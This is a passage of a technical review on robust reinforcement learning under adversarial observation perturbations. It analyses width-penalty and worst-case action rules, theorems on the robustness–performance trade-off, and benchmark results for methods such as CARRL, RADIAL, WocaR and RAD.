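*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) gives a general limit on how large a spread penalty can safely be. A penalty proportional to the spread must never exceed the distance from the mean to the worst outcome. A similar limit applies if the score starts from the midpoint of an action's range instead of the mean. The distance from the midpoint to the worst case is half the width, and Q_L is the midpoint minus half the width. So the worst-case rule already contains the largest safe width penalty, and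 any positive λ adds to it.

### Ways to keep a preference for small widths

A designer who still wants small widths can first discard every option that another one weakly dominates, then apply further criteria only to the rest, as Troffaes (2018) does in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. In the overtaking example, this removes stopping, and the agent then follows whatever the value of λ.

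Comparing ranges takes the least computation of any way to find actions that are worse at every possible input. If one action's best case is below another's worst case, the agent can discard it. This is safe even with loose computed bounds, since Q_u is never too low and Q_l is never too high. But the test misses some of these actions. Suppose that staying in lane is worth 4, 6 and 8 at 18, 20 and 22 metres, while changing lane is worth 3, 4 and 5, with straight lines in between. The ranges overlap, so the test keeps both actions. The agent then changes lane at any λ above 0.5, even though staying is better at every distance. To prevent this, the software has to bound the difference between the two Q-values directly, for every pair of actions. The collision-avoidance network of Everett and colleagues has eleven actions and therefore 55 pairs.

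The agent could instead keep only the actions whose worst-case value is within some tolerance of the highest one, and pick the narrowest of them. With a tolerance of 0.05, only following qualifies. With 0.2, all three actions qualify, and the agent chooses to stop. A tolerance alone therefore doesn't prevent the mistake, but it limits the loss in worst-case value to the same amount at every decision, whereas the limit set by λ grows with the width. Discarding dominated actions before applying the tolerance prevents the mistake and keeps the limit fixed.

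The designer could also penalize only the downside. The score would then be the nominal value minus k times the distance from the nominal value to the worst case, with k between 0 and 1. This equals

(1 − k) · nominal value + k · Q_L.

An action that is worse in every state has a lower nominal value and a lower worst-case value, so the rule never chooses it. In the example, the agent overtakes if k is below 0.75 and follows if k is above 0.75. Raising k, unlike raising λ, trades nominal value for a better worst case.

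### Width and regret

Width measures how much a single action's value differs between states, but the agent has to choose between different actions in whichever state is the true one. Savage's minimax regret criterion compares the actions within each state. An action's regret in a state is the value of the best action there minus the action's own value, and the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

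Suppose the slower car is either 18 or 22 metres ahead, with these invented values:

| Action | 18 m | 22 m | Worst case | Width | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in lane | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Change lane | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Staying can lose at most 0.5 compared with the best choice, while changing lane can lose 4.5. Minimax regret therefore selects staying, and so does maximin, but the reduced-sensitivity rule selects changing lane if λ is above 1/6. Neither action dominates the other, so discarding dominated actions wouldn't change these choices.

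Maximin and minimax regret can also lead to different actions. Manski notes that they are equivalent only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable value is the same in every state. The certificate of Everett and colleagues limits regret, so the worst-case rule minimizes an upper bound on the largest regret, while Savage's minimax-regret criterion minimizes the largest regret itself.

Savage's criterion has its own weakness, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option can change the choice between two others. Say the car can also brake hard, which is worth 10 at 18 metres and 0 at 22. The largest regret for staying rises to 5, because staying is worth 5 less than braking at 18 metres. The largest regret for changing lane remains 4.5, and for braking it is 9. The agent now changes lane instead of staying, even though it doesn't brake. This can't happen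 with maximin or the reduced-sensitivity rule, because each action's score depends only on that action's values.

### Why an action's range may be wide

In practice, the Q-values and their bounds are approximate, so an action's computed width can be large because its value does depend on the true state, because the network's output changes erratically with its input, or because the bounds are loose.

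These causes add up:

computed width = width of the true values + distortion by the network + looseness of the bounds.

If the network's Q-values are always within α of the true ones, the distortion is between −2α and 2α. Unlike looseness, distortion can be negative, because a network may also miss a real difference.

An engineer can find an upper limit on the looseness term by running the network on many states from the perturbation set. The sampled range can't be wider than the network's real range, so the difference between the computed and sampled widths is the most that loose bounds could have added. In the earlier collision-avoidance example, looseness accounts for at most 0.14 at the lower end. Separating the other two causes requires information from outside the network. For example, the engineer could use a simulator to place the other car at 18 metres and then at 22, take the same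 action each time, and compare the average returns.

Whether a penalty makes sense depends on the cause. Loose bounds are unrelated to how good an action is, and the remedy is to tighten them. If the action's value really depends on the true state, Q_L already includes the danger, because an attacker who can choose any state in the set can't push the value below Q_L. An extra penalty then adds no protection and only counts the good possibilities against the action. An erratic network is therefore the most promising reason for a penalty.

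A small width doesn't mean that an action is safe, because the value of an action that is certain to fail barely depends on the input. Suppose the car could also drive into the barrier, which ends the run and is worth 0 wherever the other car is. The width is zero, so the score is 0 at every λ. The score for following falls below 0 when λ exceeds about 1.33, and the score for stopping falls below 0 when λ exceeds 5, so above 5 the agent drives into the barrier.

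### The case for penalizing width

The best argument for the rule is that the agent shouldn't fully trust its Q-values. If an action's true value can be lower than the network's estimate by up to κ times the action's width, its lowest possible true value is Q_L − κ · width. This is the reduced-sensitivity score with λ = κ, so the rule becomes maximin applied to the true values. With κ = 1, following could be worth as little as 0.10 and stopping as little as 0.20. Stopping is then a reasonable choice even though its estimated value is lower in every state, because the estimates may be wrong.

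This argument works only if the errors are larger for wide actions, since equal errors would leave the choice unchanged. A network's estimates are plausibly less accurate where they change abruptly, but they can also be wrong where they are flat. If an action was rare in training, the network may give it nearly the same value for every input because it has learned nothing about it, and the penalty would then favour that action. A designer who can measure the errors, for example in a simulator, would do better to subtract them than to use width as a substitute.

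The Q-values are also calculated as if every reading from the next step on will be correct. But an action whose value depends heavily on the current distance may lead to a situation where the next decision depends on the distance too, and where another bad reading would be costly. For example, a car driving close behind another has to keep reacting to the distance, while a stopped car has fewer decisions left to get wrong. In some tasks, the Q-values of wide actions may therefore be the most overestimated, and a width penalty would partly correct for that.

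Predictability may also be valuable in itself. Someone who manages a fleet of delivery robots might accept slower trips in exchange for more reliable arrival times. If the reward omits reliability, the better action could have a lower Q-value in every state. Including reliability in the reward is more direct than relying on width, which captures only part of it. A Q-value is an average over chance events, so an action that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability in every state has a Q-value of 0.5 and a width of zero, even though its result is unpredictable.

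## Theorems on whether low sensitivity must cost performance

A self-driving car makes many decisions a minute, so an attacker who causes a small loss at each one can cause a large total loss. Zhang and colleagues model such attacks as a state-adversarial decision process, which adds an adversary to the usual states, actions, rewards and discount factor. At each step, the adversary sees the true state s and chooses which state in an allowed set B(s) to show the agent. The agent bases its action on the state it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on s. If the only restriction is a maximum distance between the true and observed states, B(s) is the perturbation set around s.

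The adversary's choice depends only on the current true state. The agent's policy uses only the current observation and may choose actions at random. A policy's attacked value in a state is its expected discounted return from that state against its strongest adversary, and its clean value is the same quantity with no adversary. For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's actions are the states it can show the agent and its reward is the agent's loss. Finding a policy with the best attacked values is harder, and such a policy may not exist.

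### An example where robustness has a price

Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example that has three states arranged in a ring. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It receives a reward of 1 for moving in state 1 or staying in states 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary can show the agent any state at any time.

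| Policy | Clean value from states 1, 2, 3 | Attacked value from states 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |

The first policy is the best one when there is no attack. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The coin-flip policy earns 50 with or without the attack, because its choice does not depend on what the agent sees.

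Here, unlike in an ordinary decision process, a random policy can outperform every deterministic one. Every deterministic policy that reacts to its observation earns 0 under attack, and the two that ignore it earn less than 50 from state 1.

No policy is best from every state, either. To match the policy of always staying, a policy has to stay whenever it sees state 2 or 3. To also earn any reward from state 1, it must sometimes move when it sees state 1. But then the adversary can show it state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, and it does worse there than if it always stayed.

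If the designer cares only about the average over the three starting states, a best policy does exist. An adversary that always shows the same state turns any policy into one that ignores its input, so no policy can do better under attack than the best input-ignoring policy. An agent that stays with probability p, whatever it sees, averages 100(1 + p)/3. Only an agent that always stays reaches the maximum of 66.7. The best ordinary policy has a clean average of 100, so the agent has to give up a third of that clean average to get the best return under attack.

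This loss depends on the agent having no memory. An agent with memory that can see its rewards could stay once, move once if it got no reward, and then stay for good. It would earn 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two states, and no attack on its observations could change that. Zhang and colleagues suggest policies with memory as a topic for later work. Many agents get no reward signal once they are in use, though, so this strategy won't always be available.

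The two rules of Everett and colleagues rank both actions equally in this example. The right action has an ordinary Q-value of 100 and the wrong one 99, because one mistake loses one unit of reward. Each action is right in some states and wrong in others, so both have a worst-case value of 99 and a width of 1, and they tie at every λ. The certificate for either action is also 1, but it covers only one decision. The adversary can force a mistake at every step, which brings the total loss to 100.

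### A bound on the gap

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attack can take from a given policy π:

largest drop from clean to attacked value ≤ α · largest D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where the maximum on the right is over all true states s and all states ŝ in B(s). D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any group of actions. It is 0 if the action probabilities are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The constant is

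α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest absolute reward).

The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and applies an existing bound on how far the values of two policies can differ. The 1 in the bracket accounts for reward lost directly through different actions, and the other term accounts for reward lost by ending up in different states.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α = 2 · (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. Values in such a task cannot exceed 100, so a drop in value cannot either. The bound is therefore informative only if the largest change in action probabilities is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.055. For a deterministic policy such as a DQN, D is always 0 or 1, so the bound is uninformative if any allowed error changes any action.

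The constant is large partly because small changes in behavior can be that damaging. Suppose the agent that always stays is changed to move with probability 0.01 when it sees state 1. Its clean value from state 1 rises from 0 to about 50, because it eventually reaches state 2 and stays there. If an adversary shows it state 2 while it is in state 1, it never moves and the value returns to 0, so a change of 0.01 in the action probabilities causes a drop of about 50. For much smaller probabilities q, the drop is close to 10,000q, about half of what the bound allows. So at this discount factor, no bound that holds for all tasks can have a constant below 10,000.

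The theorem limits the gap between a policy's clean and attacked values, but not the values themselves. Any policy that ignores its input, such as the coin flip, has a gap of zero, however bad it is. Because the theorem is about decision sensitivity, it supports training methods that keep the agent's actions steady, but it gives no reason to penalize width.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constant in a bound that does cover the level of return under attack. The bound limits how far a policy's attacked return falls short of the clean return of some comparison policy, such as the ordinary optimum. This shortfall is at most the policy's shortfall without an attack, plus α times the change the attack causes in its action probabilities, averaged over the states it visits. For the coin flip, the first term is 50 and the second is zero, so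 the bound equals the actual shortfall of 50.

They apply this to pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero. A third term then covers the return that pruning loses when inputs have no errors. They prove that pruning can never raise an upper limit on sensitivity calculated from the sizes of the weights. In the abstract, they also state that pruning never makes a policy less robust, which doesn't follow. Suppose a network outputs h₁ − h₂, and both neurons equal the input x, so the output is always 0. Removing h₂ leaves an output of x, so the network now responds to its input even though its weights have shrunk.

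### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness doesn't have to cost clean performance at all. Their argument rests on what they call the consistency assumption of policy. Let Q* be the optimal Q-values. The assumption is that for every state s and every s′ in B(s),

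argmax over a of Q*(s′, a) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a).

The assumption is that every state the adversary can show has exactly the same best actions as the true state. If that holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, because the adversary can't make it take a wrong action. The assumption fails in all three states of the ring, since moving is best in state 1 and staying is best in the others, so there is no contradiction with Zhang and colleagues.

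The assumption is stronger than it looks. If the distance to the car ahead can be anything from 5 to 100 metres and the reading can be off by 2 metres, the best action at 5 metres must also be the best at 7, then at 9, and so on up to 100. The same action would have to be best at every distance, so the car wouldn't need the sensor. The assumption is more believable for video games, where changing each pixel by one grey level doesn't turn one possible screen into another.

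Li and colleagues argue that it holds with rare exceptions. They prove that any exception must lie within the error radius ε of a state where two actions tie or where Q* jumps. They assume such states are so scarce that the exceptions fill a share of the state space of order εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. This seems too optimistic to me as a general claim about continuous tasks, because if Q* is continuous, ties must separate the regions where different actions are best.

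In two dimensions they form a line, and the exceptions form a band along it. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, the band within ε of a line of length 1 covers about 2% of the area, while ε² is 0.01%. A policy may also spend much of its time near such a line, as a car does when about to brake.

A better defence is that mistakes between actions of nearly equal value lose little return. An error that changes each optimal Q-value by at most δ can change the chosen action only where the action gap is at most 2δ, so even a whole run of wrong choices loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that limit is 2, in a task where returns can reach 100. The designer can then keep the ordinary optimal policy, which gives up no return on clean inputs and loses at most 2 under attack. In the ring, δ is 1 and the limit is 200, which is too large to be useful.

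*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a result of the same form for uncertainty about the effects of actions rather than about observations. Some ordinary optimal policy is always within σH₀ of the best robust one, where σ is the size of the uncertainty and H₀ depends on the task. A designer who can tolerate a loss of σH₀ can ignore the uncertainty. With a smaller tolerance, an ordinary optimal policy may or may not be good enough.

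In their 2025 follow-up, Li and colleagues drop the assumption and instead let the adversary show only states with the same best actions as the true one. In the ring, it could swap states 2 and 3 but could not disguise state 1, so the ordinary optimal policy would still get 100. This restriction makes the conclusion true almost by definition, and real sensor errors aren't limited in this way.

Li and colleagues also explain why trained networks are fragile anyway. Training usually reduces a network's average error, which can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong in a few places. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network picks the wrong action in slivers of width 0.0001, spaced 0.01 apart. It is wrong in only 1% of states, so its clean return may be excellent. But every state is within 0.01 of a sliver, so an attacker who can shift the input by 0.01 can always cause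 a mistake. Li and colleagues prove that in some tasks this can happen however small the average error is, whereas a small enough limit on the largest error leaves the network vulnerable only near states where the best action really changes. In principle, removing this kind of sensitivity need not reduce clean return, because the network was already choosing the wrong action in the slivers.

### Capping the clean return given up

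When robustness and performance do conflict, the designer can decide in advance how much performance to give up. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) first requires the policy's clean return to be within a tolerance of the best achievable, then looks for the most robust policy among those that qualify. This ordering of goals is called lexicographic because dictionaries likewise sort words by their first letter before their second.

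They consider random noise rather than an adversary, and measure robustness by how much the noise reduces return. Policies that ignore their input again score perfectly under any noise, which is why the cap on clean losses matters. The ring example shows how much robustness a policy can gain under such a cap. The table gives averages over the three starting states. With random observations, the agent sees one of the three states at random at each step.

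| Policy | Clean | Random observations | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary optimum | 100 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Stay in 2 and 3, move 10% of the time in 1 | 97.2 | 65.6 | 8.0 |
| Always stay | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A policy that gives up less than 3 points of clean return achieves most of the improvement possible under random observations, but it still earns almost no return against an adversary.

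Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a policy that respects the tolerance, provided that the underlying learning method converges. The proof relies on a result from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) that algorithms for such ordered goals converge. If the learning method only finds a local optimum, the tolerance is measured from that optimum rather than from the true best. Because the real noise is unknown, the algorithm minimizes how much a made-up noise would change the policy's action probabilities, rather than the return lost to the real noise. The theorem limits how much return the policy gives up when there is no noise, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of robustness.

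The method worked well in small grid worlds, with the tolerance set to 1% of the clean return. In a task with moving obstacles, noise cut the ordinary policy's return from 0.91 to 0.23 and the lexicographic policy's from 0.91 to 0.77. In a task with lava to cross, the ordinary policy fell from 0.95 to 0.50 and the lexicographic one from 0.93 to 0.92. The algorithm had trained with the same kind of noise used in these tests. Under a different, milder noise, the lexicographic policy still did better than the ordinary one, earning 0.75 against 0.50 in the obstacle task and 0.92 against 0.84 in the lava task.

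Two other papers take a finished policy and calculate how large the errors can be before the loss exceeds a chosen limit. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) does this for errors in the observed state, and *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does it for errors in the assumed relation between states and observations. Neither calculation shows whether another policy could tolerate larger errors with the same clean return.

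### Linear control, where the trade can be calculated

Engineers can calculate the trade-off exactly for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and noise. The usual goal is to minimize the average of a quadratic cost, such as the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort.

In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that the optimal controller for such a system can be extremely fragile when it relies on noisy measurements. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, work through a version of his example. The optimal controller has a cost of 137,300, but the system becomes unstable if the control acts 0.07% more strongly than expected, or about 2% more weakly. Since there is only one sensor and one control, a sensor that reads 0.07% too high has the same effect. A policy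 they trained by reinforcement learning had a cost about 8% higher and was nearly as fragile, with limits of 1.1% and 3.7%.

They then trained policies while randomly scaling the control by up to 40% in either direction. Larger scaling made the policies more robust but worsened their performance. Adding more random disturbance to the system doesn't help, and in Doyle's example it makes the optimal controller even more fragile.

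The loss in performance from lowering sensitivity can be modest. In a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, the optimal controller tolerated changes of only about 0.9% in control strength. Policies trained without any scaling performed at most 18% worse than the optimum, and the most robust of them tolerated a 31% increase in control strength.

The controller that performs best against an adversary can perform worse than the ordinary controller when there is no adversary. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves upper and lower bounds on this loss. The adversary disturbs the system itself, while the controller sees the true state. A parameter g sets the penalty on these disturbances, so a smaller g means a stronger adversary. For large g, both bounds are proportional to 1/g⁴, so halving g makes them about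 16 times as large. The lower bound is above zero for most systems, so for those systems some loss is unavoidable. The upper bound is small if the controls can easily steer the system in every direction, and the lower bound is large if disturbances easily build up under the ordinary controller.

The table describes a system with one variable, x. At each step, x changes by the control u plus random noise of variance 1, and the cost is x² + u². The controller sets u to −k times its reading of x. The third column gives results when the readings have random errors of variance 1. The last column gives the maximum cost an adversary can cause per unit of squared push.

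| k | Clean cost | Cost with noisy readings | Cost per unit of push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.41 | 1.79 | 2.26 | 6.9 |
| 0.62 | 1.62 | 2.62 | 3.6 |
| 0.76 | 1.67 | 3.21 | 2.7 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.0 |

The ordinary optimum is k = 0.62. Raising k to 0.76, the value given by Lee and colleagues' method at g = 2, adds 3% to the clean cost and cuts the damage from pushes by 24%. Raising k to 1 adds 24% to the clean cost. The clean cost grows with the square of the change in k from the optimum, while the damage from pushes falls roughly in proportion to the change, so a small increase in k reduces the damage while adding little to the clean cost.

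The opposite change is best when the readings are noisy. The best k is then about 0.41, which makes the controller respond less to its readings. This raises the clean cost by 11% and lowers the cost under noisy readings by 14%, but it nearly doubles the damage from pushes. Low sensitivity to the input therefore protects against bad readings but can make other dangers worse.

Lee and colleagues find a similar trade-off in estimating the state from measurements, which can be severe if the measurements contain little information about some part of the state. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that a trade-off also exists when a system learns to estimate its state from camera images. The estimator that is most accurate for the noise in its training data tends to do poorly when the real noise differs. More varied training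 data makes it more robust but limits its accuracy in normal conditions.

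## Experiments that change how the agent chooses actions

Everett and colleagues report no experiment with λ above zero, so they did not directly test the reduced-sensitivity rule. No later paper appears to have tested it either, and later papers that mention CARRL compare their methods with the worst-case rule. One of Everett and colleagues' experiments varies a different quantity, also called λ, which stands for how cooperative another agent is. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) uses the name "CARRL" for an unrelated way of training self-driving cars.

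The nearest evidence comes from the experiments with the worst-case rule, which varied the assumed radius. These bear on λ for a simple reason. If no neuron is undecided, each Q-value is a linear function of the input over the whole perturbation set. The worst case is then the value at the reading minus d, where d = ‖ε ⊙ c‖_q, and the width is 2d. The reduced-sensitivity score becomes

Q(o, a) − (1 + 2λ) · d.

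Multiplying every radius by 1 + 2λ multiplies d by the same factor, so the worst-case rule with those larger radii gives the same score as the width penalty. An agent with λ = 0.5 acts like a worst-case agent that assumes errors twice as large. The match is exact only while the network stays linear over the larger set, so it is a rough guide that works best for small radii. Still, an experiment that assumes too large a radius gives some idea of what a width penalty would do.

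### The worst-case rule in three tasks

In cartpole, the pole-balancing task, an attack of radius 0.075 cut the ordinary DQN's return from 200 to 105. The attacker can shift all four readings at once (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is turning). For the angle, 0.075 is about 4 degrees, and a run ends when the pole tilts by more than 12. With the worst-case rule and an assumed radius of 0.1, the return went back up to 200, averaged over 200 random starts. Because 200 is the maximum, a policy that lets the pole wobble but never drops it gets a perfect score, so this task would not show whether caution made the balancing slightly worse.

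The return fell steeply when the assumed radius was large, whatever the size of the attack. Under attack, the best assumed radius was close to the attacker's. Under random noise, which rarely pushes the readings all the way to their limits, the best radius was smaller than the noise limit.

Too much caution can do more harm in the collision-avoidance task. The agent moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among eleven changes of heading, while a second agent travels straight to its own goal without giving way. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 for never arriving. Each data point averages 100 trials across five random seeds. Assuming a larger error in the other agent's position reduced collisions under both attack and noise. Reward rose as the assumed error radius increased to about 0.1 metres, then dropped significantly beyond about 0.2. At 2 metres, the agent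 ran away and never reached its goal, even though its readings were correct.

The agent runs away because of the worst-case rule. If the other agent could be anywhere within 2 metres of its reported position, many routes to the goal might end in a collision, and the rule ranks a certain reward of 0 above a possible −0.25. Everett and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to loose bounds and the poorly learned Q-values mentioned earlier. A width penalty would probably make this worse, because never arriving is worth 0 wherever the other agent is, so its value range has almost no width. Under the linear approximation, an agent that uses a radius of 0.1 and λ above 0.5 acts as if it used a radius above 0.2, where reward had already dropped.

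The third task was Pong. An attacker shifted the ball down by up to seven pixels in the agent's input, so an ordinary DQN put its paddle too low and missed. The defended agent considered every position the ball could have been shifted from and picked the action with the highest worst-case value. Over 50 games for each combination of settings, the return was highest when the assumed shift roughly matched the real one, and fell when the agent assumed a larger shift. The test favoured the defence, which correctly assumed that the attacker moved only the ball, and only downwards.

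Knowing the form of the attack also keeps screens that the game can never produce out of the perturbation set. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), whose method also chooses actions by their worst case, gives an example from Pong. A white bar always has a brightness of 236 out of 255, but allowing an error of up to 15 per pixel admits any value from 221 to 251. An agent that guards against these impossible screens is more cautious than it needs to be.

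The attackers in all three tasks were also fairly weak. In cartpole and collision avoidance, the attack takes one gradient step towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and is designed for an agent that follows the ordinary DQN rule. An attacker who knew about the worst-case rule could look for readings that lead to bad actions under that rule. The recovery to 200 in cartpole therefore shows that CARRL works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

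Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL against a second agent that deliberately steers into the first. CARRL does not model such behavior, but assuming a larger position error makes it keep its distance, which reduced collisions. Reward rose less than it did under false readings. With a cooperative second agent and correct readings, the defence made little difference.

Replacing Fast-Lin with a slower linear program that gives tighter bounds barely changed the rewards in collision avoidance. Fast-Lin's looser bounds act like a slightly larger radius, so it did a little better when the assumed radius was too small for the attack and a little worse when the radius was too large.

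The computation was also fast enough, averaging under 2 milliseconds per decision for the collision-avoidance network. The 2019 version by Lütjens and colleagues took about 20 milliseconds because it handled the eleven actions one at a time. In Pong, checking every ball position takes eight runs of the network for a shift of up to seven pixels. The reduced-sensitivity rule would also need upper bounds, but CARRL's certificate already uses them.

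### A penalty that the network never trained with

Both of Everett and colleagues' rules leave the trained network unchanged. This may be a weakness, because the agent then chooses different actions from the ones its Q-values are based on.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) tested when to apply a related penalty. Its network predicts a distribution of returns for each action, and the penalty lowers an action's score if that distribution is spread out. The spread comes from chance events instead of input errors. The agent had to balance a pole whose length differed from the one in training, with the penalty applied only during training, only when choosing actions after training, or in both phases. Using it in both phases worked best. Using it only after training gave mediocre results, which the paper attributes to the agent taking different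 actions from those it had learned with. A width penalty could have the same problem, though nobody has checked.

### The regret-based defence

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, built a sensitivity penalty into the learning itself. Their method, called RAD, compares the reward for an action at the observation with the lowest reward for the same action in any nearby state, and adds up this gap over time:

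gap(o, a) = R(o, a) − min over s of R(s, a) + γ · (expected gap from the next step on).

R is the immediate reward, and s ranges over the perturbation set. RAD-DRN, the version for discrete actions, trains a network to predict the accumulated gap for each action, much as a DQN learns Q-values. The agent then picks the action with the smallest predicted gap. During training, the algorithm estimates the lowest nearby reward from ten sampled states, so it needs a simulator that can compute the reward in states the agent isn't in, and it produces no certificate.

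Belaire and colleagues call the accumulated gap an approximation of regret, but it is closer to width than to Savage's regret because it compares the same action in different states. In the earlier heavy-rain example, staying in lane was better by 3 at every distance, so its regret in Savage's sense was zero. But its value fell from 6 at the reading to 4 in the worst case, a gap of 2.

The gap still differs from width in two ways. Width runs from the worst case to the best, whereas the gap runs only from the observation down to the worst case, so an action isn't penalized because the true outcome might be better than the observation suggests. The gap is also measured in immediate rewards rather than Q-values, which reflect what is likely to happen later. In Pong, where the reward is zero until someone scores a point, moving the ball a few pixels usually leaves the immediate reward unchanged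 but can change the Q-value a lot.

Choosing the smallest gap ignores how much reward an action earns, just as the reduced-sensitivity rule does at a very large λ. An action that earns 0 in every nearby state has a gap of 0. One that earns 1 at the observation and at least 0.8 nearby has a gap of 0.2, so the agent would reject it. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that RAD-DRN can be too conservative, and suggest a variant that maximizes

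value − β · gap,

where β sets the amount of caution. If the same policy determines the value and the gap, this equals the discounted sum of (1 − β) times the reward at the observation plus β times the lowest nearby reward. With β between 0 and 1, the variant is a learned version of the downside-only penalty from decision theory, and it would prefer the second action. The reduced-sensitivity rule goes further, since it starts from the worst case and then subtracts more.

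In practice, the variant is cruder than its formula because it only lets the agent choose between the action with the highest value and the one with the smallest gap to its worst case. This can exclude a sensible compromise. In the overtaking example, overtaking has the highest value at the reading (0.90) and stopping has the smallest gap (0.03), so the agent couldn't choose following at any β, even though following has the best worst case. The paper gives no value for β and doesn't compare different ones.

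RAD has two other versions. RAD-PPO applies the gap to PPO, a popular algorithm that trains a network to output actions directly. RAD-CHT trains the agent against a series of increasingly effective attackers.

### Scores against CARRL, RADIAL and WocaR

Belaire and colleagues compared these methods with CARRL and with two methods that change the training, RADIAL and WocaR. RADIAL limits how large the training loss can become under input errors, while WocaR also trains the agent on an estimate of its worst-case return. They used two attacks, one based on gradients and one using an attacker trained separately against each defended agent, with a radius about 20% larger than the one used to train RAD. In the video games, the attacker could act only on every fifth step so that not every run would end in failure.

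The table gives the clean return followed by the lower of the two attacked returns in four games.

| Method | BankHeist | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 1,325 → 0 | 21 → −21 | 33.9 → 0 | 43,380 → 1,193 |
| CARRL | 849 → 790 | 13 → 6 | 18.5 → 15.4 | 26,510 → 22,100 |
| RADIAL | 1,349 → 997 | 21 → 11 | 33.2 → 24.0 | 44,501 → 23,119 |
| WocaR | 1,220 → 1,154 | 21 → 18.7 | 31.2 → 19.8 | 44,156 → 12,750 |
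| RAD-DRN | 1,340 → 1,170 | 21 → 14 | 33.2 → 27.7 | 42,900 → 27,150 |
| RAD-PPO | 1,340 → 1,301 | 21 → 20.1 | 33.0 → 29.0 | 42,805 → 33,960 |

CARRL's clean returns were 36% to 45% lower than the ordinary DQN's, while RAD-DRN's were at most 2% lower. Under attack, CARRL lost a further 7% in BankHeist, about 17% in Freeway and RoadRunner, and more than half its score in Pong. In BankHeist, the gradient attack reduced CARRL's return from 849 to 790, a smaller percentage drop than RAD-DRN's, from 1,340 to 1,211. But in all four games, RAD-DRN's lowest return under attack was higher than CARRL's clean return.

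The worst-case rule appears to cause large losses, but their size depends on the assumed radius. Belaire and colleagues don't state which radius they gave CARRL, so a poor choice of radius may explain part of the losses.

RAD-DRN does poorly on Pong, where its score fell from 21 to 14 under both attacks, while WocaR kept at least 18.7. Belaire and colleagues explain that the network learns little from the gap when rewards are rare or nearly the same for every action. This explanation fits the formula, since the immediate reward in Pong rarely depends on the ball's exact position. But RAD-PPO uses the same gap and kept at least 20.1, so the training algorithm must matter too.

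The results in simulated driving are less one-sided. On a multi-lane highway, the trained attacker cut CARRL's score from 24.4 to 4.9 and RAD-DRN's only from 24.9 to 22.7. But when the road merged with another, CARRL's score stayed at 12.6 against the trained attacker and was slightly higher than RAD-DRN's under the gradient attack (12.0 versus 11.8). At a roundabout, CARRL scored 9.75 against the trained attacker, the highest of any method, but only 5.9 under the gradient attack. Some of the average scores have large standard deviations. For example, RAD-DRN averaged 18.8 on the highway under the gradient attack, with a standard deviation of 24.6.

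### When few actions change but the score collapses

Belaire and colleagues argue that methods like RADIAL make attacks less likely to succeed but don't reduce the harm from those that do. They illustrate this in the highway environment with an attacker that attacks only at selected times. Without an attack, every method scored about 22.

| Measure | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD-DRN | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT |
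| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score under attack | 4.16 | 6.63 | 9.9 | 18 | 20.1 |
| Attempts that changed the action | 5% | 12% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Attempted attacks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

RADIAL had the lowest decision sensitivity and the worst score. RAD-CHT changed its action most often but lost only about 2 points, plausibly because the regret-based agents keep more distance from other cars, so one wrong action seldom causes a crash. If so, how often an attack changes an agent's action is a poor measure of how much harm the attack does.

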